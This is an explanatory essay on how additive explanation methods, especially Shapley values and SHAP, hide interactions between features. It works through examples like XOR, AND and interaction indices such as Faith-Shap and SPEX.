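# How independence assumptions in explanation methods hide interacting features

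## What it means for features to interact

Explanation methods are tools for working out why an AI model produces the outputs it does. They are needed because developers specify how a neural network learns, but not what it learns. The trained model is a huge body of arithmetic that nobody wrote line by line. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models can do and what people know about how they do it. An explanation method narrows this gap by replacing the model with something smaller, most often a list of scores.

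Each score belongs to a feature, which is a property of an input, or of the model's internal state, that an explanation treats as one unit. For inputs, the choice of unit is fairly free. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025), a paper on explaining language models, uses single words for film reviews, whole sentences for encyclopedia articles and patches for images. According to *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024), producing the scores requires deciding which behaviour of the model to explain, what it means to remove a feature, and how to summarise the results of many removals in a few numbers.

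Many of these methods are additive, meaning that they give each feature its own score and treat the joint effect of the features as the sum of those scores. Kang and colleagues give an example where this goes wrong, "Her acting never fails to impress", which a model that classifies reviews rates as positive. Explanations with one score per word credit both "never" and "fails" with positive sentiment, though neither word is praise. Blanking out "never" turns the rating negative. The positive sentiment comes from the two words together, and separate scores for each word can't show that.

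### Features inside a model

Features can also be inside the model, and describing those requires a few terms. A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block then processes each position by itself. Both blocks add their outputs to a running vector called the residual stream, which passes to the next layer. The numbers at a given layer and position are the model's activations.

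The residual stream is a sum of what the blocks have written into it, as the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes. But each block computes its contribution by applying nonlinear functions to the whole stream, so two features that are separate terms in the sum can still interact in the next layer.

How does a vector hold features at all? The usual answer is the linear representation hypothesis. Think of a vector of d numbers as a point in a space with d dimensions. The hypothesis says that each feature corresponds to a direction in this space, and that the vector is a sum:

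activations = (intensity of feature 1 × direction 1) + (intensity of feature 2 × direction 2) + …

The classic example of features combining by addition comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Much current practice relies on this idea. Linear probes read a property from activations by a weighted sum, and sparse autoencoders rewrite activations as a sum of a few learned directions.

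Whether the linear representation hypothesis is true depends on the version. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong form, in which all features are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. Engels, Michaud and colleagues found counterexamples to the strong form in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. These were circular features, and the survey lists days of the week and months of the year. When they moved the hidden state along the circle, the model's output changed predictably. The weak form is nearly impossible to refute, because any feature that isn't a direction can be treated as an exception. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim to name the model, the place in the model, the feature and the data.

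Chris Olah made a different distinction in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), between the claim that each feature takes up one dimension and the claim that features combine by addition and scale with intensity. A circular feature violates the first claim but may still satisfy the second. Olah cared much more about the second, and wrote that if it failed, it would be "back to the drawing board".

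### Measuring an interaction

Take two features, A and B, each either on or off, and write f for the model's output. Four runs of the model cover every case. The interaction between A and B is

f(A and B) − f(A) − f(B) + f(neither)

where f(A) means the output with A on and B off. Put differently, it is what B adds when A is on, minus what B adds when A is off. If A makes no difference to what B adds, the interaction is zero and the function is additive. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, give a useful picture: treat the four outputs as heights above the corners of a rectangle. A zero means that a flat plane passes through all four points, and the size of a non-zero value tells how far they are from flat.

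The idea of feature interaction is much older than neural networks. Enouen and Liu, in *A Detailed Survey of Machine Learning Interpretability*, trace it to the statistics Ronald Fisher developed for farm trials in the 1920s, and credit John Tukey with identifying non-additivity as the key property in 1949.

The size of an interaction depends on the scale of the output. Suppose two features each double the odds of some answer, so that the odds go from 1 to 2 with either feature alone and to 4 with both. The interaction is 4 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 1. On a log scale, the interaction is zero because each doubling adds the same amount. Tsang and colleagues measure interactions on a model's logits, the raw scores that it converts to probabilities, so a finding of no interaction there may not hold for the probabilities.

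### AND and XOR

Two small functions of two features show how much an additive explanation can miss. In both, each feature is on half the time, independently of the other. The best additive estimate starts from the average output and adds or subtracts each feature's individual effect, which is its contribution averaged over the other feature's states.

AND outputs 1 only when both features, A and B, are on. Its average over the four possible inputs is 1/4. The average rises to 1/2 when A is on and drops to 0 when A is off, so A shifts it by 1/4 in either direction, and B does the same.

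| A | B | AND | Best additive estimate | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 | −1/4 | +1/4 |
| on | off | 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 |
| off | on | 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 |
| on | on | 1 | 3/4 | +1/4 |

The variance of the output is 3/16. The two individual effects contribute 1/16 each, and the leftover column, which comes from the interaction of 1, contributes the last 1/16. Individual effects therefore account for two thirds of the variance and the interaction for one third. One of the estimates is −1/4, which an AND gate can't output, but someone who saw only the two scores would still get the roughly correct idea that both features push the output up.

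XOR outputs 1 when exactly one of the features is on.

| A | B | XOR | Best additive estimate | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| on | off | 1 | 1/2 | +1/2 |
| off | on | 1 | 1/2 | +1/2 |
| on | on | 0 | 1/2 | −1/2 |

The output averages 1/2 whether A is on or off. Both individual effects are zero, so the best additive estimate is the same number on every row and leaves the whole variance of 1/4 unexplained. The interaction is −2. Anyone who scored the features one at a time would conclude that both are useless, although together they determine the output completely.

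The same decomposition works for any number of on/off features. O'Donnell (2012) proves in *Analysis of Boolean Functions* that every function of such features has exactly one expansion with a coefficient for each subset of the features, and that its variance is the sum of the squared coefficients, excluding the empty subset's. In his running example, a majority vote of three, the individual effects account for three quarters of the variance and the three-way term for one quarter. The pairwise terms account for none, even though every pair interacts in every context. The other two voters form an AND when the third is off, with an interaction of +1, and an OR when it is on, with an interaction of −1. These interactions cancel on average, so a search for average pair effects would miss them.

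The split also depends on how often the features occur. If A and B are each on only a tenth of the time, individual effects account for about 18% of the variance of AND and about 78% of the variance of XOR. The four-run interactions are still 1 and −2, since neither function has changed. XOR looks close to additive only because A and B are rarely on together. Individual effects can therefore explain a high share of the variance because the data rarely contains the combination of features that would reveal the interaction.

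### Three assumptions that people run together

When somebody says that an explanation treats features as independent, they may mean any of these:

- The features are statistically independent in the data, so that knowing one says nothing about the other.
- Their effects on the output add.
- Each has its own direction in the activations, from which a weighted sum and a threshold can recover it.

Whether two features are statistically independent depends on the data, whether their effects on the output add depends on the function the model computes, and whether each has its own direction depends on the model's internal representation. None of these properties implies another. For example, suppose a toy network receives two fair coin flips, stores each in its own activation and outputs their XOR. The flips are independent and both can be read from the activations, but their effects on the output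 don't add at all.

Suppose the network outputs A + B, but B always equals A in the data. The effects add by construction, even though the features are completely dependent. Each feature has a variance of 1/4, but their sum has a variance of 1 rather than 1/2. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) shows that, in general, the variance divides cleanly among features and groups of features when the features are independent, but covariances distort the split when they are dependent.

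A network could store two independent coin flips, A and B (each 0 or 1), in a single number, A + 2B, which a later layer unpacks to output A + B. The flips are still independent and their effects on the output still add, but no single threshold on the stored number recovers A, because A is 1 when the number is 1 or 3 and 0 when it is 0 or 2.

Real data can contain both interactions and statistical dependences. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) illustrates this with house prices. Longitude and latitude interact: each predicts price poorly alone, but together they predict it much better because they identify the location. Closeness to the ocean is useful alone but redundant once the coordinates are known, because it is statistically dependent on them. A single importance score per feature combines the two effects.

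The effects of an interaction and of correlation between the inputs can cancel. König and colleagues build a case where the target is X₁ + X₂ + √6·X₁X₂ and the two inputs have a correlation of 0.5. Each input alone explains exactly half of the variance, and both together explain all of it. The target X₁ + X₂, which has no interaction, gives the same figures when the inputs are independent. The boost from the interaction exactly offsets the overlap between the inputs, so someone who checked only whether the separate figures sum to the joint one would conclude that the inputs neither interact nor overlap.

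The best-known case involving directions comes from a model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Lee and colleagues recount how Neel Nanda and co-workers trained linear probes to tell black stones from white ones and got only 62–75% accuracy. Probes trained to tell the current player's stones from the opponent's reached 99%. The two descriptions differ by an XOR: a stone is black if it belongs to the current player and Black is to move, or if it belongs to the opponent and White is to move. Whether a feature has its own direction can therefore depend on which of two equally sensible features the researcher looked for. A successful probe also does not show that the model uses what the probe found. Lee and colleagues insist on separating these claims, since only an intervention on the activations can test for use.

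### Why explanations add anyway

People still use additive explanations mostly because they require far fewer numbers. An additive explanation of n features needs n scores, while a full account needs one for each of the 2ⁿ subsets of those features. For the six words of "Her acting never fails to impress", that is 6 scores against 64. For 20 features, a full account needs about a million scores, and Kang and colleagues put the practical limit of earlier interaction methods at roughly 20 inputs. For a text of 1,000 words, the number of subsets has 302 digits.

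If a function is additive, one run with every feature off, plus one run for each of the n features alone, is enough to predict the output for all 2ⁿ combinations exactly. Each feature's score can also be interpreted without the others. Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over every order of adding features, still give one score per feature when the function is not additive, and that is a large part of their appeal.

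Experimenters made the same trade-off long before computers. In farm trials, every additional combination required another expensive run, and Enouen and Liu note that statisticians often ignored interactions among three or more variables or assumed they were zero. Running a model is far cheaper than growing a crop, but explanations with many terms are still hard to read. Fumagalli and colleagues call the full set of 2ⁿ terms difficult to interpret, and *What Are Shapley Interactions, and Why Should You Care?*, from the software project shapiq, promotes interaction scores but acknowledges that explanations become harder to read as more of them are included. Limiting an explanation to pairs can still leave too many terms, since a text of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs.

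## How Shapley values divide joint effects among single inputs

Shapley values are one of the most common ways to give each feature in a non-additive model a single score. They come from a 1953 paper by the game theorist Lloyd Shapley on how the members of a team should share what they earn together. Explanation methods based on them treat the features as the team and the model's prediction as the earnings. The best-known of these methods is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017.

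The calculation starts from a number v(S) for every set S of features, which stands for the model's output when only the features in S are available. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = sum over all sets S without i of: [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The first bracket is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second is how much the output changes when i is added to the features in S. The formula therefore gives the average change in the output when i is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features one at a time.

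Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Residuals*, use the function f = x₁ + 2·x₂·x₃ as an example. The three inputs are independent and average zero, and the case to explain is (1, 1, 1), where the output is 3. With no features available, the output averages 0. With x₁ alone it averages 1, because the product x₂·x₃ still averages 0. With x₂ alone or x₃ alone it stays at 0, and adding x₁ to either gives 1. With x₂ and x₃ together it is 2. There are six orders:

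| Order of arrival | x₁ adds | x₂ adds | x₃ adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| x₁, x₃, x₂ | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| x₂, x₁, x₃ | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| x₂, x₃, x₁ | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| x₃, x₁, x₂ | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| x₃, x₂, x₁ | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three features have a Shapley value of 1. Whichever of x₂ and x₃ is added later gets credit for the whole joint effect of 2, and each is added later in half of the orderings, so each averages 1.

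This procedure is appealing because it is the only rule with all four of these properties: the scores add up to the total, interchangeable players get equal scores, a player who never adds anything gets zero, and the scores for the sum of two games are the sums of the scores for each. But these properties are defined in terms of v, and a model doesn't come with a v. Somebody has to construct it, and doing so introduces the first assumption about independence.

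### Filling in the missing features

A model needs a value for every input, so computing v(S) requires replacing the missing features. One option is a fixed baseline, such as all zeros. The other common options average over values from the data. Independent sampling draws the missing features without regard to the available ones, while conditional sampling draws them only from cases that match the available ones. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two methods agree only when the features are statistically independent.

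Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, showed how much the answers can differ. Their model, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, has two inputs but uses only the first. Each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and x₂ always equals x₁. For the case (1, 1), the output is 1 and the average output is 1/2, so the difference to divide between the two inputs is 1/2.

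| Available features | v, independent filling in | v, conditional filling in |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1/2 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only where x₂ is available alone. Independent draws don't reflect that x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1, so adding x₂ never changes v. It scores 0 and x₁ gets the full 1/2. With conditional draws, whichever feature is added first raises v from 1/2 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets half of the credit, 1/4, even though the model never uses x₂.

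Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP using conditional averages. Because these are hard to compute, they approximated them with independent draws, assuming that the features are independent. Other researchers then tried to improve SHAP with better conditional estimates. Janzing and colleagues thought this was a mistake because independent draws were already the right method. They argued that a program's inputs cause its output, however the corresponding things in the world relate to each other. To find out what one input does, you set it and leave the rest alone, which is what independent draws do.

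Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found the same problem on real data. They trained a linear model on 442 diabetes patients to predict disease progression, and the model used only three of its ten features. Conditional Shapley values still gave the other seven non-zero scores. Someone using these scores to check whether a model relies on a protected attribute could wrongly conclude that it does. Conditional scores are also unreliable when data are sparse. If every value in the explained case occurs nowhere else in the data, the first feature added is enough to identify that case, and all features get equal scores no matter what the model computes.

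The problem with independent draws is that they produce impossible inputs. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper from the group behind Shapley residuals, gives the example of a data set whose third feature is the product of the first two. Drawing the third feature independently almost always breaks that relation. The model was not trained on such inputs, so its outputs on them are more or less arbitrary, but they still go into the scores. Slack and co-workers (2020) exploited this with models that discriminated on real cases but not on the artificial ones, so the explanations looked fair. Independent draws can also miss proxies. If a lender's model uses neighbourhood as a stand-in for race, race scores zero, while conditional scores can reveal the connection.

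Kumar and colleagues called the choice a catch-22. They also showed that conditional scores depend on which features are listed. Suppose a model multiplies two independent inputs, A and B, that are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. When both are +1, each scores 1/2. Listing an exact copy of B as a third feature raises A's conditional score to 2/3 and gives B and its copy 1/6 each, although the model's predictions on real data stay the same.

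*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argued that the choice between independent and conditional draws should depend on the application. It calls independent draws "true to the model" because only features the model uses can receive credit. Conditional draws are "true to the data", since they preserve the correlations between features. I think that position is sensible, but the choice is still disputed. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls it "a source of controversy" and computes both variants on US census data. Sarpong and Commey don't favor either rule, but they want every study to report which one it used.

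A third proposal uses causal relations between the features. In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) set the available features by a hypothetical intervention in the world and let the missing ones respond. If f = x₁ and x₂ is a copy of x₁, x₂ gets half the credit when it causes x₁, and none when x₁ causes x₂ or something else causes both. Their example is a bike rental model that uses temperature but not season, applied to two days at 13°C, one in autumn and one in winter. Drawing the missing features independently gives both predictions the same explanation, although 13°C is warm for winter and cool for autumn. The causal version gives season a share of the credit because season affects temperature. This method requires knowledge of the causal structure, and Sivill and Flach (2023), in *Shapley Sets*, report the objection that this requirement holds back adoption.

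### Splitting joint effects equally

When the features really are independent, the choice between independent and conditional draws doesn't matter. The Shapley value still contains an assumption about joint effects, and it is easiest to find by splitting the output into one term for each group of features, including groups of one, much as O'Donnell does for on/off features. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, recommend this version of the formula to readers who are new to the subject:

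φᵢ = sum over all groups S that contain i of: (term for S) / |S|

A feature's Shapley value is the sum of its individual effect, half the term for each pair that includes it, a third of the term for each triple that includes it, and so on. This sum equals the feature's average contribution over all orders in which features can be added. For x₁ + 2·x₂·x₃ at (1, 1, 1), the pair's term is 2, so x₂ and x₃ each get 1, the same as x₁.

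The function x₁ + x₂ + x₃ has the same three scores at the same point, so the scores alone can't distinguish it from the first function. Yet raising x₂ from 1 to 2 adds 2 to the first function's output and only 1 to the second's.

Kumar and colleagues proved in 2020 that if a model multiplies independent inputs that each average zero, Shapley values give every input an equal share of the product, even when the inputs are very different in size. If two inputs are 100 and 0.01, their product is 1 and each scores 1/2. In a linear model with independent inputs, each input's score is instead its coefficient times its distance from its mean, which is roughly what people expect an importance score to be.

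In XOR, the equal split can reduce a feature's score to 0. Suppose the baseline is (0, 0) and we explain the output at (1, 1), which is 0. The first feature switched on raises the output from 0 to 1, and the second brings it back to 0. Each feature therefore adds 1 when switched on first and −1 when switched on second, which averages to 0. Equivalently, each has an effect of 1 on its own and takes half of an interaction of −2. Both features get the same score as a feature that does nothing, even though changing either one alone would flip the output. This exact cancellation depends on the baseline. Heskes and colleagues instead fill in XOR's missing features at random, and each feature then scores −1/4 when the output is 0.

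*Shapley Residuals* describes an admissions formula that uses only an applicant's gender and department, f = g + d − 2dg, where g is −1 for men and 1 for everyone else, d is 1 or −1, and a positive result means admission. A woman who applies to department 1 gets 0 and is rejected, while a man who applies there gets 2 and is admitted. If both features average zero, the woman's Shapley values for gender and department are both 0.

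The same thing happens with real data. Kumar and colleagues trained a small decision tree that used the light level and the hour to predict whether an office was occupied. In one case, the light level raised the predicted probability by 0.16 when the hour was missing and lowered it by 0.24 when the hour was available. The score for light is the average of these two effects, −0.04. A reader would take light to be nearly irrelevant to this prediction, even though it matters a lot whether or not the hour is available.

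Summaries over a whole data set lose more. The usual measure of a feature's overall importance is the average size of its Shapley values, ignoring the sign. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent and equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability, and compare two models:

| Model | Score of x₁ | Average size |
|---|---|---|
| x₁·x₂ | x₁·x₂ / 2 | 1/2 |
| (x₁ + x₂) / 2 | x₁ / 2 | 1/2 |

The figures for x₂ are the same. The two models' importance charts would therefore be identical, even though the product is all interaction and the additive model has none. Plotting the individual scores against the feature's value separates them. In the additive model, every case with x₁ = 1 scores 1/2. In the product, half of those cases score 1/2 and the other half −1/2, so the points spread out vertically. Such plots get messier with more features. In a bike rental model that Enouen and Liu examined, an interaction between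 hour and working day was recognisable in the Shapley values, but mixed with the effects of other features.

An individual effect and an interaction can also cancel before the scores are averaged. For x₁ + x₂ + 2·x₁·x₂ with the same inputs, the score of x₁ is x₁ + x₁·x₂, which is zero whenever x₂ = −1. The average size of this score is 1, the same as that of each part alone. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) suggests adding the absolute values of the parts instead, which would give an average of 2.

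### How much is at stake in practice

In *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, Gosiewska and Biecek (2020) tried to find out how often interactions matter for individual predictions. Their example is a two-year-old boy in second class on the Titanic, to whom a random forest gave a 96% chance of survival. When they added his features in the order sex, class, age, second class lowered his chances by about 7 percentage points. In the order sex, age, class, it raised them by 48. SHAP gave class a single score of 24 points, which doesn't show this difference.

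They then built a method that adds features step by step but keeps two features together when their joint effect differs clearly from their separate effects. They ran it on 28 data sets with four models each: a random forest and three boosted tree models, with trees of depth 1, 2 and 3. They explained 50 cases per data set and model, for a total of 5,600 explanations.

Gosiewska and Biecek report that about 71% of the explanations contained interactions. This doesn't match their own tables, where the counts add up to 2,036 explanations, or 36%:

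| Model | Explanations with an interaction (of 1,400) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, depth 1 | 205 | 15% |
| Boosted trees, depth 2 | 466 | 33% |
| Boosted trees, depth 3 | 650 | 46% |
| Random forest | 715 | 51% |

The first row should be zero, because trees of depth 1 make an additive model. Gosiewska and Biecek attribute the nonzero result to correlations in the data. Another possible cause is the scale, since boosted classifiers of this kind are usually additive in log odds, not in probabilities. In either case, some of the detections in the other rows may be spurious too. The benchmark suggests that interactions are common in ordinary models of tabular data, but I would not put much weight on any particular percentage.

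Shapley residuals, which Kumar and colleagues proposed the year after, measure how much each feature's contribution depends on which other features are present. The method treats every set of features as a corner of a cube, with an edge between any two sets that differ by one feature. For each feature i, it looks for numbers on the corners whose differences match what i adds along its own edges and are zero along all other edges. An exact solution exists only if i adds the same amount to every set. Otherwise, the method finds the best approximation by least squares. The solution's value at the corner with all features is i's Shapley value, and its error is the residual.

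With two features, the residual is half the size of the interaction. For XOR, the residual has size 1 and the score is 0. For light in the office example, the residual has size 0.20 and the score is −0.04. In x₁ + 2·x₂·x₃, only x₂ and x₃ have nonzero residuals.

Residuals reflect interactions in the model when missing features are filled in with independent draws. With conditional draws, they also reflect dependence in the data. For x₁ + 3·x₂ at (1, 1), with inputs that have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation α, the conditional scores are 1 + α and 3 − α, and both residuals are 2α. The model is additive, but at a correlation near 1 its two features get almost equal scores. Residuals also take a lot of computation, because they require v for every set of features. Kumar and colleagues say the practical limit is 20 to 30 features, and they left open whether people would make better decisions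 with residuals.

Enouen and Liu offer a cheaper check that works for larger models. They first prove that Shapley values can settle every hypothesis about a model only if none of the candidate functions contains interactions. In their definition, with conditional filling in, this includes the overlap between redundant features. The check is to train a generalized additive model, which adds up one curve per feature, on the same data. If it can't match the accuracy of the original model, they advise against trusting the Shapley values. These were their results:

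| Task | Additive model | Some interactions allowed | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals (error, lower is better) | 17.4% | 6.2% | 6.6% |
| Tree cover (accuracy) | 72.4% | 82.2% | 80.4% |
| 200 bird species in photos (accuracy) | 33.2% | 46.8% | 65.0% |

On the first two tasks, a model with a modest number of interactions matched the network. On the photos, even a model that could combine blocks of three by three image patches fell far short. Enouen and Liu acknowledge that such a gap could arise partly because additive models are harder to train well. The gap also measures how much accuracy depends on interactions, not how wrong any given explanation is. Passing the check doesn't guarantee much when features are correlated, either. An additive model would fit x₁ + 3·x₂ perfectly, but the conditional scores would still blend the two features.

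### Negative interactions

Chang, Lee and Choi conclude in *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games* (ICLR 2025) that the Shapley value also rests on an implicit game-theoretic assumption, that interactions are non-negative. They rewrite the value as what a feature adds on its own plus a weighted sum of its interactions with every other feature in every context, so negative interactions lower the score. If a game has no negative interactions, each player adds more the larger the team already is, so everyone has a reason to join the full team and it makes sense to divide what the full team earns. Without that assumption, the formula still produces numbers, but the argument for calling the shares fair no longer holds.

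Neural networks have plenty of negative interactions, because features often do the same job or push an output that is already near its ceiling. Chang and colleagues illustrate this with eight on/off features and the function

max(x₁, x₂, x₃, 4x₄) + max(6x₅, 6x₆, 6x₇, 7x₈)

Feature 8 yields 7 on its own, and feature 4 yields 4. When all features are on, feature 8 scores 2.5, less than feature 4's 3.25, because feature 8 has close substitutes and feature 4 doesn't.

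Chang and colleagues address this by dropping the negative interactions from the sum, which gives feature 8 a score of 7 and feature 4 a score of 4. On a film review with the phrase "can hardly be taken seriously on any level", ordinary Shapley values highlighted only "hardly be", while the new scores picked out the whole phrase. However, the new scores no longer add up to the output. In the example with eight features, they total 32, while the output is 11. For XOR at (1, 1), both features would score 1 although the output is the same as at the baseline. These scores correctly show that both features matter but wrongly imply that together they raise the output. Chang and colleagues caution against removing all negative interactions where a drop in the output is meaningful, as in regression.

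### In defence of the scores

Shapley values include every joint effect in the scores of single inputs, and the scores always add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline or average output. But they don't show where the joint effects are. *Explanation of Machine Learning Models of Colon Cancer Using SHAP* (2022) notes that the scores can identify important features, but not whether a feature matters through its individual effect or through interactions. SHAP users have had a partial remedy since *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced separate scores for pairs of features.

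Sivill and Flach grant that the three equal scores for x₁ + 2·x₂·x₃ make sense as a measure of each feature's contribution to the change in the prediction. They still use the function as an example of misleading scores, because changing x₂ or x₃ would have twice the impact of changing x₁. They would rather give x₂ and x₃ one joint score.

The scores for that function can be defended if they are read only as a record of contributions. This defence hardly works for XOR, the admissions formula or the office light, where the joint effect cancels the feature's own effect, so the score doesn't even show that the feature is important. The defence also requires that people know what the scores mean. Kumar and colleagues (2020) cite a study by Kaur and co-workers in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP shows and still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment.

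## Scores for pairs and groups of inputs

One way to keep joint effects visible is to give pairs and larger sets of features their own scores. For a pair, the obvious starting point is the four-run interaction, which measures how much A changes what B adds. In a model with many features, its size can change with the state of the others, so a single score for the pair has to average over them. The Shapley interaction index does this much as the Shapley value does for one feature. With n features, the index for A and B is

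I(A, B) = sum over all sets S without A and B of: [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] × [ v(S, A and B) − v(S and A) − v(S and B) + v(S) ]

The second bracket is the four-run interaction with the features in S switched on. The weights in the first bracket add up to 1, and each size of S gets the same total weight.

For XOR at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), there are no features outside the pair, so S can only be empty and its weight is 0! × 0! / 1! = 1. The output is 0 with neither feature, 1 with either alone and 0 with both, so the index is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. The index is nonzero because the features interact, even though both of their Shapley values are 0.

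However, the scores no longer sum to the change in output from the baseline. The two Shapley values and the index total −2, but the output is 0 in both cases. The index counts the joint effect a second time, because the Shapley values already divide the whole change among single features.

Three later methods correct the total. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2023) introduced n-Shapley values, where n is now the size of the largest set that gets a score. For n = 2, the method keeps each pair's index and subtracts half of it from the Shapley value of each feature in the pair. In XOR, each feature then scores 0 + 1 = 1 and the pair scores −2, for a total of 0. In the office example, where the light level had a Shapley value of −0.04, light would score 0.16 and the pair of light and hour would score −0.40.

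The other two methods, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap, give the same three numbers for XOR, but the methods' scores differ when a model contains interactions larger than the sets they score.

### Interactions that are too large for the explanation

Take an AND of four features, all on, with a baseline where all are off. The output is 1, and all of it comes from a single four-way interaction. An explanation limited to single features and pairs has ten scores, four for the features and six for the pairs:

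| Method | Each feature | Each pair | Total of the ten scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values with the interaction index | 1/4 | 1/3 | 3 |
| n-Shapley values, n = 2 | −1/4 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/5 | 3/10 | 1 |

A reader would not learn from any of these rows that the features work only as a group of four. The negative scores are especially misleading, since switching on a feature never lowers the output of an AND.

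The rows differ because the four properties that uniquely determine the Shapley value for individual features do not determine a unique rule for sets, so each method needs an extra requirement. Shapley-Taylor scores a single feature by what it adds to the baseline and assigns all remaining effects to pairs. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) instead uses weighted least squares to choose the scores that best predict v across all sets of features, while matching the baseline and the full output exactly.

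Tsai and colleagues illustrate the difference with a team of 11 people. One person alone produces nothing. In a team of two or more, each person contributes 1, but friction within each pair reduces output by 0.1, so the full team produces 11 − 5.5 = 5.5. Shapley-Taylor gives each person 0, because nobody produces anything alone, and spreads the 5.5 over the 55 pairs. Each pair gets +0.1, as if people worked better together. Faith-Shap gives each person about 0.95 and each pair about −0.09, close to the actual values of 1 and −0.1. If friction rises to 0.2 per pair, the full team produces 0 and all the Shapley-Taylor scores are 0.

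### Additive models with interaction terms

These disagreements disappear if the explanation scores large enough sets of features. Generalized additive models have one curve per feature, and people often extend them with terms for pairs or larger groups. Bordt and von Luxburg proved that if a model's largest interaction involves n features, then n-Shapley values, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap of order n all recover its terms exactly, so they agree. This holds when independent draws fill in the missing features, but with conditional draws it holds only if the features are independent.

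Ordinary Shapley values are the case n = 1, so they recover models without interactions, even when the individual effects are curved. Bordt and von Luxburg checked this on an additive model trained on US census data about travel. When they plotted one feature's SHAP values for many people, the points fell almost exactly on the model's curve for that feature. In models with interactions, joint effects scatter the points, and scoring larger sets of features gradually removes this scatter.

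Exact recovery doesn't settle how much of an effect is individual and how much is joint, since the same function can be written as a sum in several ways. AND of two features, both on, shows this:

| Missing features | Starting value | A | B | A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| On half the time, independently | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Both rows add up to 1 and describe the same function, but all of the output is joint in the first row and less than half is in the second. Bordt and von Luxburg showed that every way of splitting a function into such terms corresponds to a rule for computing v, and vice versa. People who disagree about how to fill in missing features are therefore also disagreeing about how much of a prediction counts as interaction.

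They also measured how much interaction standard classifiers contain on four small data sets. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the answers of the most similar training cases, had a very high degree of interaction but tended to be less accurate than an additive model. It is easy to explain by showing people those training cases. So a model with many large interactions can still be easy to understand, though a list of feature scores may be the wrong way to explain it.

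Interactions among many inputs are difficult to estimate even in small models. Bordt and von Luxburg tried to recover checkerboard patterns, which contain only one interaction, by averaging over up to a million sampled cases. They could estimate a three-way interaction precisely, but they could only detect a seven-way interaction, not measure it well. With too few samples, the estimates also showed effects of smaller groups that weren't in the function.

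### Finding the few interactions that matter

For language models, the first obstacle is the number of sets to score:

| Inputs | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 166,167,000 |

Recent methods avoid going through every interaction by assuming that only a few are large. There is decent evidence for this. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that the largest 3–5% of interactions were enough to reproduce a language model's outputs on masked inputs with little error. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) found that most interactions were close to zero across several models and data sets. But computing every interaction is possible only for short inputs, and even then a small percentage can be a lot to read. With ten inputs, 3% of the 1,024 possible terms is about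 31.

SPEX, the method by Kang and colleagues, uses the expansion with one coefficient for each subset of the inputs. It hides words in patterns that sort the coefficients into 256 groups, so that the model's outputs give only the sum of each group. If few coefficients are large, most groups contain at most one large one. To find which subset that coefficient belongs to, SPEX repeats the runs with certain words switched from hidden to visible or the reverse. This flips the coefficient's sign if its subset contains an odd number of the switched words, so the sequence of signs identifies the subset. The switches follow an error-correcting code, so SPEX can tolerate some wrong signs.

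The number of model runs for n inputs is about 3 × 256 × 5 × log n, with three different groupings and a code that handles interactions of up to about five inputs. With base-2 logarithms, that is about 26,000 runs for 100 inputs and 38,000 for 1,000, so ten times as many inputs need only about 1.5 times as many runs.

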